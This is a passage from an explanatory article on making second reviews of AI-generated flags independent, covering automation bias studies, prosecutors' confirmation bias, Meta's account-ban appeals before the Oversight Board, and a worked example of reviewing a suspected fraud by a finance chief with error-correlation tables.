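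Song describes two earlier experiments with similar results, but treats them as tentative. In one, a second round of review in the same session produced 62% more false alarms and found no more real errors. In the other, a chain of reviewers who could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them.

### People who check an AI's flags

A human reviewer doesn't share the agent's parameters and may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the finance chief always works late in the last week of a quarter. But a reviewer who starts from the agent's verdict may adopt it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice and discount whatever contradicts it.

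In one study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the study measured how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often real products give it.

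The effort it takes to disagree also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If a reviewer could confirm one of the finance agent's flags with a click but had to write a paragraph to dismiss it, they would probably confirm too many.

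*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four negative studies used experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the positive ones used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. This suggests that a professional auditor would resist a bad flag better than a typical experimental subject. Expertise may not be reliable protection, though, since the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

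Some working practices help reviewers defer less to an AI. Liu and Gao cite research showing that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations are less dependable. They help when checking them is much easier than solving the problem alone, but otherwise they can make people more trusting. A fluent paragraph about a pattern of evasive behaviour is hard to check, and may only make the accusation more convincing. A plain warning that the AI may be wrong is also worth giving, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that it reduces how much of an AI's bias people absorb.

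The reviewer also needs permission to disagree. *Beyond Automation* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The paper warns that a clinician without time, information and independence becomes a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overruling the system should not hurt a reviewer's career, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. A company that measures its reviewers by how many flags they close per hour gives them all the same reason to agree with every flag, so adding reviewers won't make their errors independent.

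### Changing the decision-maker

Another approach is to hand the case to someone new partway through. *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2019) tested whether changing the decision-maker between arrest and prosecution would reduce confirmation bias. Forty Swedish prosecutors assessed eight scenarios. In some they decided for themselves whether to arrest the suspect, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided.

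The prosecutors were reasonably balanced up to and including the decision to prosecute. Before that decision, they could argue against the conclusion they favoured. After pressing charges, they leaned more towards confirming guilt. By contrast, a group of 60 law and psychology students favoured guilt for arrested suspects at every stage. Experience may explain why the prosecutors were more balanced at first, but it evidently didn't protect them once they had committed to prosecuting.

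A new decision-maker hasn't committed to the arrest but can still read about it in the file. In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin had 60 police officers either decide themselves whether to apprehend a suspect or hear that another officer or a prosecutor had decided. The officers' questions presumed guilt more often after an apprehension. Replacing the decision-maker therefore seems most useful when the replacement isn't told about the first decision.

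The prosecutors' results also suggest that a company should get its second opinion before it suspends the finance chief or makes a formal accusation, because afterwards the people involved have a decision to defend. Appointing a devil's advocate may help at the same stage, since O'Brien and Ellsworth's readers became less biased when they had to think of reasons why their suspect might be innocent. But a devil's advocate who works from the agent's file and reports to the person who accepted the flag shares two causes of error with the first review.

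### Appeals against account bans at Meta

Meta bans Facebook and Instagram accounts partly on the basis of automated flags, and its appeals show what happens when a second review resembles the first. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, decided its first case about a permanent ban. It upheld the ban on an Instagram user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board considered the user's earlier violations relevant because they showed that warnings hadn't changed the user's behaviour, but it didn't treat them as decisive. That is a reasonable use of remembered flags, because the threats were serious evidence on their own.

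Many other users wrote to the Board about their own bans. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and others said they had never received an explanation or couldn't appeal at all. The Board called much of this anecdotal, but said appeals are "not effective if they run the same decision through the same automated process". The same is true of any second review. In the formula, this is a correlation of 1. If the process wrongly bans 10% of innocent users, an identical appeal process confirms all of those bans.

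The Oversight Board suggested letting users give written reasons, so that the second review has information the first one lacked, and prioritizing human review in borderline cases. It thought this most important for bans that follow a single violation, where one automated error makes someone lose their whole account. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these as guiding principles rather than formal recommendations.

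Some of the comments also describe how a mistaken ban can lead to evidence that seems to support it. Users who couldn't reach anyone opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, which promises access to support staff. Some said Meta then banned the new accounts too, for breaking its rule against returning after a ban. If the first ban was wrong, the second violation happened only because of it, but a reviewer who counted violations would see a repeat offender.

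CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a high-school student whom Meta accused of sexually exploiting a minor and told that no further review was possible. Another family facing the same accusation got their daughter's account back only after the broadcaster intervened, when Meta admitted, "We got this wrong". The problem seems to have outlasted the Board's decision. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that relies on Canadian news reports, describes a Toronto woman whose appeal Meta closed within minutes in September. The speed suggests automation but doesn't prove it. Nobody outside Meta knows what share of its bans are mistaken, and news reports probably overrepresent mistakes because people whose bans were fair have less reason to write to a broadcaster.

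The Board is more independent of the first decision than an automated appeal, but Meta influences which account bans it considers. Under its current rules, the Board cannot take these cases directly from banned users. Meta referred both the threats case and the next one, which the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced on 2 December. The second case concerns an account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name, and its owner never appealed. An impartial reviewer will rarely find wrongful bans if the company that imposed them chooses the cases.

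### Who can review a suspicion about the finance chief

In Song's terms, a reviewer has "structural independence" if it isn't subordinate to whoever produced the work. When the accused person is senior, the reviewer must not be subordinate to that person either, which rules out most of the obvious candidates.

A second copy of the agent doesn't depend on the finance chief for a salary, but it shares the first copy's model and usually its case file. An accountant in the finance department knows the ledgers but has reason to fear the finance chief, their boss. An internal auditor may be suitable unless the auditor's budget or promotion depends on the finance chief. An outside accounting firm may also be suitable, unless the finance chief decides whether to renew its contract.

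The remaining option is the board of directors. Many companies have an audit committee of directors who don't run the business day to day, and it can hire its own accountant or lawyer. Directors can be biased too, but their biases probably differ from the agent's, which is what independence requires. They may have appointed the finance chief and not want to admit a mistake, or they may want a scapegoat for a bad year.

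The committee's chair could take the role of the forensic case manager. The chair sends the accountant a dozen first payments to new suppliers, approved by several officers, and asks which need explaining. The March payment is among them, but nothing distinguishes it from the others. The accountant works from the original bank records and contacts the signatories and suppliers directly, so the second review doesn't repeat gaps in the agent's file. The accountant submits a signed conclusion before learning the agent's assessment, and receives the same fee whatever the conclusion.

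The agent must also send its flags about the finance chief to the committee automatically. If the flags go to the finance department first, the finance chief can decide which ones anyone reviews, much as Meta decides which bans reach the Oversight Board.

The company can estimate how independent its reviewers are by looking for shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. Suppose the agent and the accountant each judge 200 payments that the company knows to be honest, and each wrongly questions 20 of them. If their errors are independent, they should both question about two of the same payments. If they both question about 11, their errors correlate at about 0.5, and the committee should give their agreement much less weight than it would give two independent opinions.

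### Delay, confidentiality and missed wrongdoing

An independent review takes time, and the delay can hurt both sides. Meta was slow to look at the threats, and the journalist had to use her contacts there to get action. The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed their behaviour if Meta had responded to earlier violations sooner. It criticised Meta for having no adequate step between its ordinary penalties and a permanent ban, and suggested a substantial but temporary suspension for cases with mitigating factors.

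The finance committee can likewise hold payments to the March supplier for a few days without accusing anyone. Suppose the next invoice is for $50,000 and the company would lose all of it if the supplier were fictitious. At a 5.7% probability of theft, the company would lose an average of $2,850 by paying the invoice, so the hold is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. A threat to someone's life would justify acting at once and reviewing afterwards.

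Each additional reviewer might also repeat an accusation against an officer who is about 94% likely to be honest. An accountant who receives a dozen unmarked payments can't leak a suspicion that nobody has mentioned, so withholding the flag protects the officer's reputation as well as the accountant's judgement. Using a second company's model means sending payment records to another provider. A small open-weight model on the company's own servers would avoid this, and its errors would probably overlap less with the agent's, but it would make more of them. The five small models in Hossain and colleagues' comparison averaged 66% accuracy on a task where guessing scores 50%.

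The most serious drawback is that a second reviewer may clear a thief. The table again covers the 525 invented officers with a missing signature. Each reviewer accuses 70% of thieves and 10% of honest officers.

| Rule for accusing an officer | Thieves accused (of 30) | Honest officers accused (of 495) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 21 | 50 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 15 | 5 |
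| Both must agree, errors correlated at 0.5 | 18 | 27 |
| Either can accuse, independent errors | 27 | 94 |
| Either can accuse, errors correlated at 0.5 | 24 | 72 |

Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring two independent reviewers to agree spares 45 honest officers from accusation but lets six more thieves go. Letting either reviewer accuse catches six more thieves but wrongly accuses 44 more honest officers. Independence increases false accusations under the second rule because the two reviewers make different mistakes and the company acts on all of them.

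A suspicion from either reviewer is enough reason for the company to ask for the missing document, but suspension or dismissal should require suspicion from both, along with some evidence that the first review didn't have. When the reviewers disagree, the committee will learn more by contacting the supplier than by adding a third reviewer.

A decision to clear the officer is also evidence and belongs in the file beside the flag. An independent reviewer clears 30% of thieves and 90% of honest officers, so a clearance has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the probability of theft from 5.7% to 2.0%. The Dutch tax authority usually left such clearances out of its fraud register.
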